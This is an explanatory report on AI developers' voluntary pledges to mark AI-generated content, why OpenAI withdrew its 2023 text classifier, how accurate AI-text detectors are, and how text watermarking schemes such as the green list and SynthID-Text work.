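# Why voluntary provenance commitments by AI developers erode

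## What did AI developers promise about marking AI-generated content?

Since 2023 the largest developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) have publicly promised to help people identify AI-generated content. Most of these promises concern provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. No law required them. The White House secured the first set in July 2023, and more followed at international meetings over the next ten months. Since then some of the tools behind the promises have disappeared, some have never reached the public, and others cover only part of what people see and hear online. But a few large developers now mark their images and audio more thoroughly than they did in 2023. Whether this record amounts to erosion depends first on what the companies promised, and the texts of the promises are narrower than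 the announcements that accompanied them.

### Four kinds of tool

A *watermark* is a signal inside the content itself. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes watermarks by the fact that the information sits in the pixels or the words and needs no separate channel. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a family of watermarks that hide a machine-readable signal in images, video, audio and text. A person should not notice the mark, but a matching detector should still find it after someone crops, compresses or screenshots the file.

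*Content credentials* are metadata attached to a file. Software records how someone made or edited the file and signs the record cryptographically, so that a recipient can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since. The usual standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. In February 2024 Meta, OpenAI and Google announced plans to label AI-generated content under that standard, according to Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation*. Content credentials can be combined with watermarks. NIST points out that a robust watermark is likely to survive an image being shared across platforms, while metadata gives recipients more information if it reaches them.

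A *visible mark* is a logo or label that viewers can see, like the semi-transparent logo that stock-photo agencies lay over their previews. NIST classes it as an "overt" watermark, though "watermark" alone usually means an invisible one. A visible mark needs no detector, but it is easy to edit out, sometimes by accident.

An *AI-text classifier* estimates from style and statistics whether a machine wrote a passage, so the text doesn't need to carry a mark. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. The company had built it by training a language model on pairs of texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI system.

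A detector's true-positive rate is the share of AI-generated items that it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other items that it flags by mistake. In *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), OpenAI reported a true-positive rate of 26% and a false-positive rate of 9% for its classifier on a "challenge set" of English texts. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common machine-written text is. Suppose a teacher runs 1,000 essays through a tool with these rates, and 100 of them are machine-written. The tool flags 26 of those and 81 of the 900 human-written essays, so about three-quarters of the flags are wrong. Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an item. A stricter threshold reduces both false and correct flags, so a true-positive rate means little without the matching false-positive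 rate.

For a watermark detector, a "positive" item is one that carries the particular mark it looks for, so an AI image from a company that never applied that mark is a correct negative. In October 2026 Google opened a public platform where anyone can check a file for signs of AI tools from Google or its partners, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The detector covers four companies, and Rijo (2026) stresses in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a clean result does not prove that a person made the file. How informative a clean result is therefore depends on how many developers mark their output. No single company controls that, which is one reason to want a joint promise.

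### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and trust. In the fifth, they undertook to "develop and deploy" provenance systems, watermarking or both, so that users could tell whether a picture, video or sound recording came from an AI system (full text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023).

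The mark on AI-generated content should identify the service or model that created it, but need not identify the user. The companies also promised to develop tools, or interfaces for other software, to determine whether a given item came from their own system, and to work with industry peers and standards bodies on a common technical framework. The commitment exempts content that people can readily tell from reality and content designed to be recognisable as a company's AI output, such as an assistant's default voice.

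Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

The item does not mention written text, though many people could have missed this at the time. In the press fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promise to ensure that "users know when content is AI generated", without naming a medium. DW's *AI*, a news report on the announcement, listed text among the things the companies would watermark, but then quoted a White House official who said that the scheme "applies to audio and visual content". Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New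 AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed that the announcement was broader than the detailed statement, but could not tell whether technical or political obstacles were the reason.

NIST regards text as significantly harder to watermark than images or audio. A passage has much less room for a hidden signal, small changes damage the passage more, and users can easily edit it in ways that weaken the watermark. These difficulties do not explain why the press version was so much broader than the text the companies agreed to.

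Where the commitments mention particular models, they are also limited to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and they give GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. How much this excludes depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, as the list of named models suggests, the companies exempted what they had already released, and nearly every later flagship is in scope. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine read it roughly this way, as a promise about the next generation of models, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. If "current" instead means the time of each release, only a model more powerful than everything on the market counts, and a company that releases a good image generator below that standard has no obligation under this item.

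The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which the second round of companies signed in September, keeps the same provenance item but changes its scope. The benchmark is now the most advanced model of the company making the promise. The item therefore covers the next flagship of a firm well behind the leaders, but excludes any smaller or cheaper model that a firm sells beside its flagship, however capable that model is by 2023 standards. Neither version makes clear whether the first seven companies moved to the new scope.

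Two details in the wording matter for what came later. First, the duty to mark covers systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", so each company partly controls when its own duty starts. A developer that is still working on its watermark can say that the duty has not begun. Second, the companies agree to *develop* detection tools but do not promise to let anyone else use them. The item's heading does say "develop and deploy" and mention users, so keeping a tool internal would fit poorly with the item's purpose, but it is harder to show that this would break the wording. Google's 2026 detector goes further than this clause required, since it is open to everyone and recognises content from other firms.

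Davis Wright Tremaine also found no terms on enforcement or compliance in the commitments. It noted that they could be enforced indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can treat a company's failure to keep a public promise as a deceptive practice. Under the sixth commitment, the companies promised to publish reports on new models that cover capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and societal risks, but not marking.

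In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to audit the sixteen signatories. The commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers wrote their own and split the provenance item into four yes-or-no questions, one each on marks for audio, marks for visual content, detection tools and work with standards bodies. They also found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them.

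The promises have no fixed end date. The companies intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force, but the text does not specify whose regulations would count. President Biden's executive order on AI, which built on the commitments, was later rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that this left the commitments in place.

### The G7, Munich and Seoul texts

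Three further texts followed within a year. The G7 governments published the first, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, on 30 October 2023 (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). Its Action 7 borrows heavily from the White House item, including the identifier for the model and the exemption for user data, but drops the words "audio or visual". It calls on organisations to deploy mechanisms that let users identify "AI-generated content", which on a plain reading includes text. It is also clearer that the detection tools should let users check an item.

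The code is broad but qualified. It asks organisations to adopt the mechanisms only "where technically feasible", and each organisation is the first judge of feasibility. It asks them only to "endeavor" to develop detection tools. A developer that thinks text watermarks do not yet work well enough can leave its text unmarked and still follow the code.

The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct has no list of signatories. Companies could endorse it in their own statements, as the start-up Inflection did in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. The G7 governments published the code without monitoring tools to hold organisations to account, but committed to developing proposals for them.

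Twenty companies announced the second text, an accord against deceptive AI content about candidates and voting, at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, as UPI (2024) reported. They were worried about elections in more than 40 countries that year. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* later listed 27 signatories, including social platforms such as TikTok, Snap and X as well as model developers.

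*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) has the weakest provenance clause of the four. Its signatories commit to "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic audio, video and images, which a company could do for a year without marking any files. The steps apply only "through 2024". The accord excludes research demos and models mainly for business customers, but it explicitly covers open foundational models, unlike the White House text. Text is again excluded, even where the accord deals with false information about when and how to vote.

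The Munich signatories accepted a duty of transparency towards the public, which the White House text does not include for marking. Each company may choose how to meet it, whether by publishing its policies, giving updates on provenance research, or telling the public about other actions. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on elections, asked who could judge the companies' efforts "given their lack of reporting", and wanted monthly reports with details such as staffing and investment in watermarking and labels.

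The signatories of the AI Elections Accord published a company-by-company *Progress Update* covering February to September 2024. It is some evidence of effort, but weak evidence that the accord caused any of it. Adobe's entry, for example, opens with its role as a co-founder of C2PA, which existed years before the Munich meeting.

The last of the four is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen organisations accepted at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text. Signatories outside the United States include Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai in China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

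The Seoul text mentions marking in one clause, in a list of "current best practices" that the signatories affirm. The clause repeats the heading of the White House item on audio and visual content almost word for word, but omits the detail on identifiers and detection tools. The text mainly addresses severe risk, in eight numbered paragraphs on thresholds, mitigations and accountability. The duty of public transparency applies to those paragraphs, not to the clause on marking. The commitments also cover only "highly capable general-purpose" models at the frontier, so a developer could argue that they exclude specialised image or voice generators, the kind of system most likely to produce a convincing fake.

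| Pledge | Media covered | Signatories | Reporting duty on marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Audio and visual | 7 in July 2023, 8 more in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | None |
| G7 code of conduct (October 2023) | "AI-generated content", no medium named | No list; companies endorse it themselves | None; governments promised to propose monitoring tools |
| AI Elections Accord, Munich (February 2024) | Realistic audio, video and images | 20 at launch, later 27 | Public transparency, in a form each company chooses |
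| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (May 2024) | Audio and visual | 16 at launch, more by February 2025 | None |

The only document that covers writing has no list of signatories. All seven of the original White House companies also signed the other two pledges, in Munich and Seoul. These later pledges added little to what the seven had already promised about marking in 2023, and mainly brought in other firms. Even so, Midjourney, one of the best-known makers of image generators, signed neither the White House pledge nor the Munich one.

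### Erosion and breach

Erosion here means that a commitment weakens in practice, whether or not anyone breaks its wording. It can take four forms. In *withdrawal*, a company removes a tool it had offered, as OpenAI did with its classifier. In *withholding*, a company builds a tool but keeps it in-house, as OpenAI did with a watermark for ChatGPT's text. In *partial adoption*, marking covers some products, media or companies but not others. In *dilution*, the promise or the mark remains but is weaker, for example because of a softer verb, a narrower scope or a label that viewers are less likely to notice.

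The promise may have been diluted between July 2023, when the wording was "develop and deploy", and the Munich accord seven months later, which said "working toward attaching". The change in wording is not strong evidence of this, because the accord did not replace the earlier promise and had to suit platforms and security firms that make no image generators.

None of the four forms requires bad faith. Wang and colleagues observe that even well-intentioned companies may struggle with voluntary measures that need coordinated action, because such measures are less likely to move markets and reorganise supply chains. Marking needs coordinated action because a developer can sign every file it produces but still depends on other people's software to keep and display the signature.

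A company breaches a pledge only when it fails to do what the words require, so some of the most criticised decisions in this field are not breaches. Withholding a text watermark does not breach a pledge about images and sound. OpenAI's withdrawal of its classifier did not breach the White House pledge either, because the classifier judged text from many providers, whereas the signatories promised tools for audio and visual content from their own systems. OpenAI evidently read the pledge this way. In its withdrawal notice, it said that it was still researching provenance for text and described its commitment as one about "audio or visual content". The distinction also matters legally, because the Federal Trade Commission's route to enforcement depends on a company failing to keep a public promise.

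The detailed wording of the fifth commitment does not cover text, so the lack of a text watermark neither breaches that commitment nor shows that it has eroded. It does fall short of the broader aim stated in the fact sheet, that people should know when content is AI-generated, which made no exceptions for essays, reviews or news articles. Much of the disagreement over whether companies have kept their word arises because critics judge them against different documents.

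The wording does cover images and audio, but it is hard to verify whether companies complied. Only the Munich signatories had to report publicly on their marking, and they could choose what to report. Wang and colleagues therefore scored a company zero whenever they found no public documentation, though they acknowledged that it might have kept its promise without publishing proof.

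## Why did OpenAI withdraw its AI-text classifier?

OpenAI released its AI-text classifier on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, and withdrew it on 20 July, the day before the White House announced the first pledges. OpenAI cited the tool's "low rate of accuracy". The accuracy was low, but OpenAI had known this since launch day, when it published the figures.

### How the classifier worked

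OpenAI built the tool by fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a single task) on pairs of human and AI texts. The human texts came from sources such as the company's general training data and sample answers that people had written for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI split each human text into a prompt and a response, then had various language models, its own and other organisations', respond to the same prompt. Pairing texts this way makes a classifier rely less on which topics machines tend to write about and more on differences in wording.

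The classifier gave each text a score, and OpenAI set a high threshold for the public web page so that less human writing would be wrongly flagged as AI-written. It did not explain how it had chosen the challenge set behind the 26% and 9% figures, so the rates for ordinary schoolwork may have differed.

The launch post also listed six limitations. The tool was very unreliable on text below 1,000 characters (under 200 words), and it sometimes labeled human writing as AI-written with high confidence. It did much worse in languages other than English and was unreliable on code. No classifier can identify the source of very predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the text is the same whoever writes it. People could edit AI text to evade detection, and the tool sometimes gave wrong answers with extremely high confidence on writing unlike its training data. OpenAI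 advised against using it as the main basis for a decision. Its policy research director, Lama Ahmad, told CNN that the tool "will be wrong at times", according to Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI shuts down AI detector due to low accuracy* (2023).

### What a flag was worth

If AI had written 200 of the teacher's 1,000 essays instead of 100, the classifier would flag 52 of those 200 and 72 of the 800 human essays, so only 42% of the 124 flagged essays would be AI-written. The teacher would learn even less when an essay wasn't flagged. The classifier would miss 148 AI essays, which would make up 17% of the unflagged essays, and the teacher already knew that AI wrote 20% of all the essays.

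The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on *p*, the share of essays that AI wrote. It equals 0.26*p* / (0.26*p* + 0.09(1 − *p*)).

| AI essays per 1,000 | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 86 | 13% |
| 100 | 26 | 81 | 24% |
| 200 | 52 | 72 | 42% |
| 500 | 130 | 45 | 74% |

A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if AI wrote more than about 26% of the essays. Teachers do not know this share for their own classes, which is usually why they want a detector. The calculation also assumes that all human writers are equally likely to be falsely flagged, but by April 2023 there was evidence that this was wrong for other detectors.

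### False flags against non-native writers

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven popular detectors on two sets of human essays: 91 from a Chinese education forum, written for TOEFL (an English test for non-native speakers), and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

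The researchers attributed this to perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, and so does the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary. To test this explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and the average share flagged as AI-written fell to 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

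The samples were small, as the researchers acknowledged, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Test-takers in China and American eighth-graders also differ in more than their first language, though the rewriting experiment partly reduces this problem because it changed the wording of the same essays. The seven detectors included an older OpenAI tool for spotting GPT-2 output but not the January 2023 classifier, so the 61% figure does not apply to the tool OpenAI withdrew.

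### The withdrawal

OpenAI announced the withdrawal in a note at the top of the January post, and several outlets had reported it by 26 July. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool that could detect when a text is written* (2023) described the tool as "quietly sunset". The note contains no new accuracy figures and does not mention bias, so it is hard to tell what had changed since January.

OpenAI may have withdrawn the classifier because it had finished its experiment. At launch it said it was releasing the tool to find out whether imperfect detectors were useful, and the note says it was working to incorporate feedback. The classifier may also have become less accurate as people moved to newer models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March. The White House pledges made a day after the withdrawal did not cover text, although the timing looks suspicious.

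The withdrawal did not stop universities from using detectors. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-detection software, had recently announced that customers had run 65 million essays through its AI detector in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023). An Australian professor quoted by Silicon Republic thought that if OpenAI could not detect AI text, there was "probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin".

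### How much better are current detectors?

This was too pessimistic, at least about false flags. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and on AI passages of matching length and content. At a mid-range threshold, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. GPTZero missed at most 3% of the AI passages from any of the four AI models. At those rates, GPTZero would correctly flag about 194 of the 200 AI essays in the set of 1,000 and wrongly flag about 6 human ones, so 97% of accusations would be right instead of 42%.

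Later tests found similarly few false flags. The research group Epoch AI used 495 passages from before 2022 by 99 published authors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used 5,000 abstracts from the journal PNAS.

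| Test | Human texts | Pangram false flags | GPTZero false flags | Originality.ai false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 | 0.02% | Not tested | Not tested |

Pangram's developers still use a version of the paired-text method. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), they train their model on human samples and closely matching AI samples. They also use "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the model misclassifies and training it on more texts like them. The company credits this with pushing false flags towards zero.

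Not every detector has improved. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022. Pangram rated all ten as 0% AI, while ZeroGPT gave scores of up to 76% and Sidekicker scored every article at 71% or higher, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. An old open-source detector that Jabarian and Imas included for comparison flagged 95% of human passages as AI at the mid-range threshold. A school that picks a free detector from a web search could still get one worse than the classifier OpenAI withdrew.

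The evidence on non-native writers has also changed. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts that Turnitin responded to the 2023 study by reporting that its own detector showed a significant gap only on texts under 300 words. Isley, Gaebler and Goel provide better evidence in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). They ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually none from the three years before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence of more false flags for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. However, they counted only high-confidence verdicts, and applicants to a competitive programme probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate.

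Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors, none of them the commercial products above, on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. Professional editing by a human raised the rate for some detectors and lowered it for others. One of the three authors works for the editing firm that supplied the manuscripts, and the study has no native writers for comparison, so it can't show whether the detectors falsely flag non-native writers more often. Still, it suggests that bias of the kind Liang and colleagues found depends on the detector, and that a good result for GPTZero is weak evidence about a tool nobody has tested.

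### What remains disputed

Keeping false flags rare means that detectors miss some AI text. In Epoch AI's test, the three commercial detectors caught nearly everything models wrote from a simple prompt. When Epoch showed the models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the pieces, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing.

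New models cause a bigger problem. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts, and Pangram's miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. One of the detectors they trained themselves, which had seen only GPT-4's rewrites, caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards. OpenAI's classifier would probably have needed regular retraining to keep its 26% detection rate, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to pay for that because it was not selling the classifier.

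Findings differ on whether detectors can catch text rewritten by "humanizers", programs designed to help AI text evade detection. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all longer passages rewritten by the humanizer StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed around half or more. When Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, both detectors missed over 96% of AI rewrites. Both results can be right, since the humanizers and detector versions differ, but they make it unwise to rely on a claim that any detector resists humanizers in general.

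It is also unclear how a detector should classify human writing that an AI has polished. Karr and colleagues had a model refine abstracts without giving it the full papers. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The researchers treat these abstracts as a stand-in for permitted editing and conclude that honest authors run a higher risk than people who use humanizers. That conclusion seems too strong, because their prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human and did not limit the model to correcting grammar. But nobody can tell from a score alone whether the ideas were the author's, which they would need to know to enforce a rule that allows polishing and bans drafting.

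Even the best detection tools give conflicting results on real documents. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had flagged, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. Nobody knows which label is correct for those articles, and Pangram's chief executive co-wrote the study. These conflicts matter more as institutions act on the scores. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one of its tracks with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of the total.

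### What replaced the classifier

On the 2023 figures, OpenAI was right to withdraw the tool. In a class where AI wrote a fifth of the essays, most of the essays it flagged would have been written by humans, and a warning on a web page does not protect a student whose teacher ignores it. Commercial detectors later succeeded, which shows that the method had more potential than OpenAI's version suggested, but OpenAI had not promised to keep a classifier running. There is also a reasonable case for working on ways to mark AI-generated text instead. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, recommends watermarks and metadata as the main tools for general-purpose text and treats classifiers as a possible complement.

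The argument that OpenAI's commitment eroded rests on the delay that followed. In the withdrawal note, OpenAI said it was researching "more effective provenance techniques for text". OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists content credentials for images in 2024, an image watermark with a public checker in May 2026, and an audio watermark that July. Provenance for text came last, in October 2026, more than three years after the withdrawal and only in response to EU law. OpenAI had built a text watermark much earlier but had not released it.

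OpenAI's new text watermark has a narrower use than its 2023 classifier because the watermark detector recognises only OpenAI's own text. Within that limit, it is much more accurate. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that it detects about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (word fragments), at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Anyone could use the classifier for free, but OpenAI is offering the new detector to researchers first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026).

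## How does a text watermark work, and how reliable is it?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer puts into a model's output. The pattern has to be added while the model is generating text, at the step that selects each word. A watermark detector looks for this pattern, whereas an AI-text classifier relies on style. The developer designs the pattern and can therefore calculate in advance how often the detector will flag unmarked text by mistake.

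### How a language model picks words

A language model writes in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". "Grey" and "overcast" are both likely to come next, while "sugary" is not, and a random number decides between the likely words.

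A watermark changes this draw to use pseudorandom numbers, which look random but which anyone with a secret key can recalculate. The numbers usually depend on the key and the last few tokens, so a detector with the key can recover them from the text, without the prompt or the model. It then checks whether the tokens agree with the numbers more often than they would by chance.

### Aaronson's proposal

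Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, worked out one way to do this in 2022, while on leave at OpenAI. He described it that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and gave the full rule in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP.

For each token that could come next, the software calculates a number *r* between 0 and 1 from the key and the five-token sequence that the token would complete. It then picks the token with the largest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for that token. The exponent makes unlikely tokens harder to pick, because when *p* is small, 1/*p* is large, and *r*^(1/*p*) is close to zero unless *r* is very close to 1. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.7 and an *r* of 0.6, while "grey" has a probability of 0.3 and an *r* of 0.7. "Overcast" gets 0.48 and "grey" gets 0.30, so the software picks "overcast" despite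 its lower *r*. "Grey" would have needed an *r* above 0.80 to be picked.

To anyone without the key, *r* looks like a random number, and each token then wins with probability exactly *p*. This can be shown for two tokens with probabilities *p* and *q*, which add up to 1. The chance that *r*^(1/*p*) falls below *x* is *x*^*p*, so the chance that the first token wins is the integral of *p* · *x*^(*p*−1) · *x*^*q* from 0 to 1, which equals *p*/(*p* + *q*) = *p*. The scheme therefore keeps the model's token probabilities and changes only the source of the randomness.

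The detector adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)) over the text. In unmarked text this averages 1 per token. In marked text the average is higher because the chosen tokens tend to have an *r* close to 1. The increase depends on how many good options the model had. With two equally likely tokens the average is 1.5, and with ten it is about 2.9. If only one token is possible, the average stays at 1 and the detector gets no signal.

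This amount of choice is called *entropy*. In Aaronson's example of low entropy, GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99% as the next word after "The ball rolls down the". He proved that the number of tokens a detector needs grows with 1/δ² × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. Halving the entropy quadruples the length of text needed, while cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

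The length of the run is a compromise. Changing one word alters every run that contains it, so longer runs make the watermark more fragile. With very short runs, the watermark keeps favouring the same combinations, and readers may start to notice. An OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, built a prototype that used runs of five. Aaronson found that it seemed to give a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens, but OpenAI did not release it.

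### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes splitting the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before generating each token. The software makes the split with a random number generator seeded by the previous token. In the simplest version, the software never picks a red token. A person who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens about half the time, so a long passage with no red tokens almost certainly came from the model.

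This simple version damages the text. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but half the time it would land on the red list. The researchers therefore proposed a softer rule, which adds a constant to the model's raw score for every green token before the software turns scores into probabilities. Their main analysis used a constant of 2, which multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If two words each have a probability of 50% and only one is green, the green word's probability rises to 88%. A red word with a probability of 99% falls to 93% at worst.

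Unlike Aaronson's scheme, the green list changes the word distribution. The change is larger where the model has several good options than where it has only one.

The detector counts green tokens and compares the count with what would be expected in unmarked text. If *G* of *T* tokens are green and each list holds half the vocabulary, the test statistic is *z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4), the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected *T*/2.

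An unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If a passage contains 120, *z* = (120 − 100)/√50 ≈ 2.8, a score that about one in 430 unmarked passages would reach. An 800-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens would contain 480, against 400 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √200, so *z* ≈ 5.7, which about one in 130 million unmarked passages would reach. When the proportion of green tokens stays the same, *z* grows with the square root of the passage's length.

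Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested flagging a text only if *z* is above 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. The 800-token text passes that threshold and the 200-token text does not. At 60% green, a text needs about 135 tokens to be flagged at a 1% false-positive rate, 400 at *z* = 4, and about 565 at a rate of one in a million. Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic may want the one-in-a-million rate, though most research uses 1%.

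These false-positive rates assume that each token has an independent chance of being green, but repetition can break that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name 30 times will contain 30 green tokens because of a single chance result. Counting each distinct pair of tokens only once fixes this.

In the original tests, OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, and the detector caught 98.4% of them at the strict threshold. Most of the passages it missed had low entropy, often because the model was reproducing memorised text.

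### The SynthID-Text tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes in full Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which picks each token through a knockout tournament. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to make a seed. Scoring functions then use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a series of pseudorandom scores, each 0 or 1.

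With three functions, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities, possibly with repeats, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the higher scorer on the first function advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The four winners then compete on the second function and the last two on the third. The final winner becomes the next token. The researchers generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates, so they also provide a vectorised calculation.

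The detector recomputes the scores for every token in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. In the first round, the winning token's score averages 0.75 if the two candidates were different tokens but only 0.5 if they were the same. If one token has a probability of 99%, the two candidates are identical about 98% of the time, and the round adds almost no evidence. Extra rounds add evidence, but each one uses up some of the entropy, so later rounds add less.

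A match between two candidates leaves the word distribution unchanged on average, because both are ordinary draws from the model and, over all possible seeds, each is equally likely to win. With three candidates, the distribution can change. Suppose the software draws "grey" twice and "overcast" once. A fair pick among the three would give "grey" a two-thirds chance, but because both copies share one score, its chance is 58%. Google calls the two-candidate version *non-distortionary* and uses it in Gemini. The version with more candidates, which it calls *distortionary*, gives a stronger signal but somewhat lower quality.

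The non-distortionary guarantee also has limits. If the same four tokens recur, the seed repeats too, and the repeated bias can make the model loop over the same text. SynthID-Text therefore skips the watermark when those four tokens have already appeared together in the response. In the configuration Google tested, the guarantee covers one response at a time, and answers to the same prompt become somewhat more alike.

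| Scheme | How the software picks a token | What the detector measures | Effect on word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's proposal | Largest *r*^(1/*p*) | Sum of ln(1/(1 − *r*)) | None |
| Green list | Random draw after a boost to green tokens | Share of green tokens | Shifts them towards green |
| SynthID-Text, two candidates per match | Knockout on pseudorandom scores | Average score | None, on average over seeds |
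| SynthID-Text, more than two per match | Same | Same | Shifts them, for a stronger signal |

Aaronson called Google's scheme, SynthID-Text, "extremely similar" to his own in *Theory and AI Alignment*, written up from an October 2025 talk. Dathathri and colleagues compared the two and found SynthID-Text easier to detect in text of the same length, particularly when entropy was low.

### Does the watermark make the text worse?

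Google ran the largest test on live Gemini traffic. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down across nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant.

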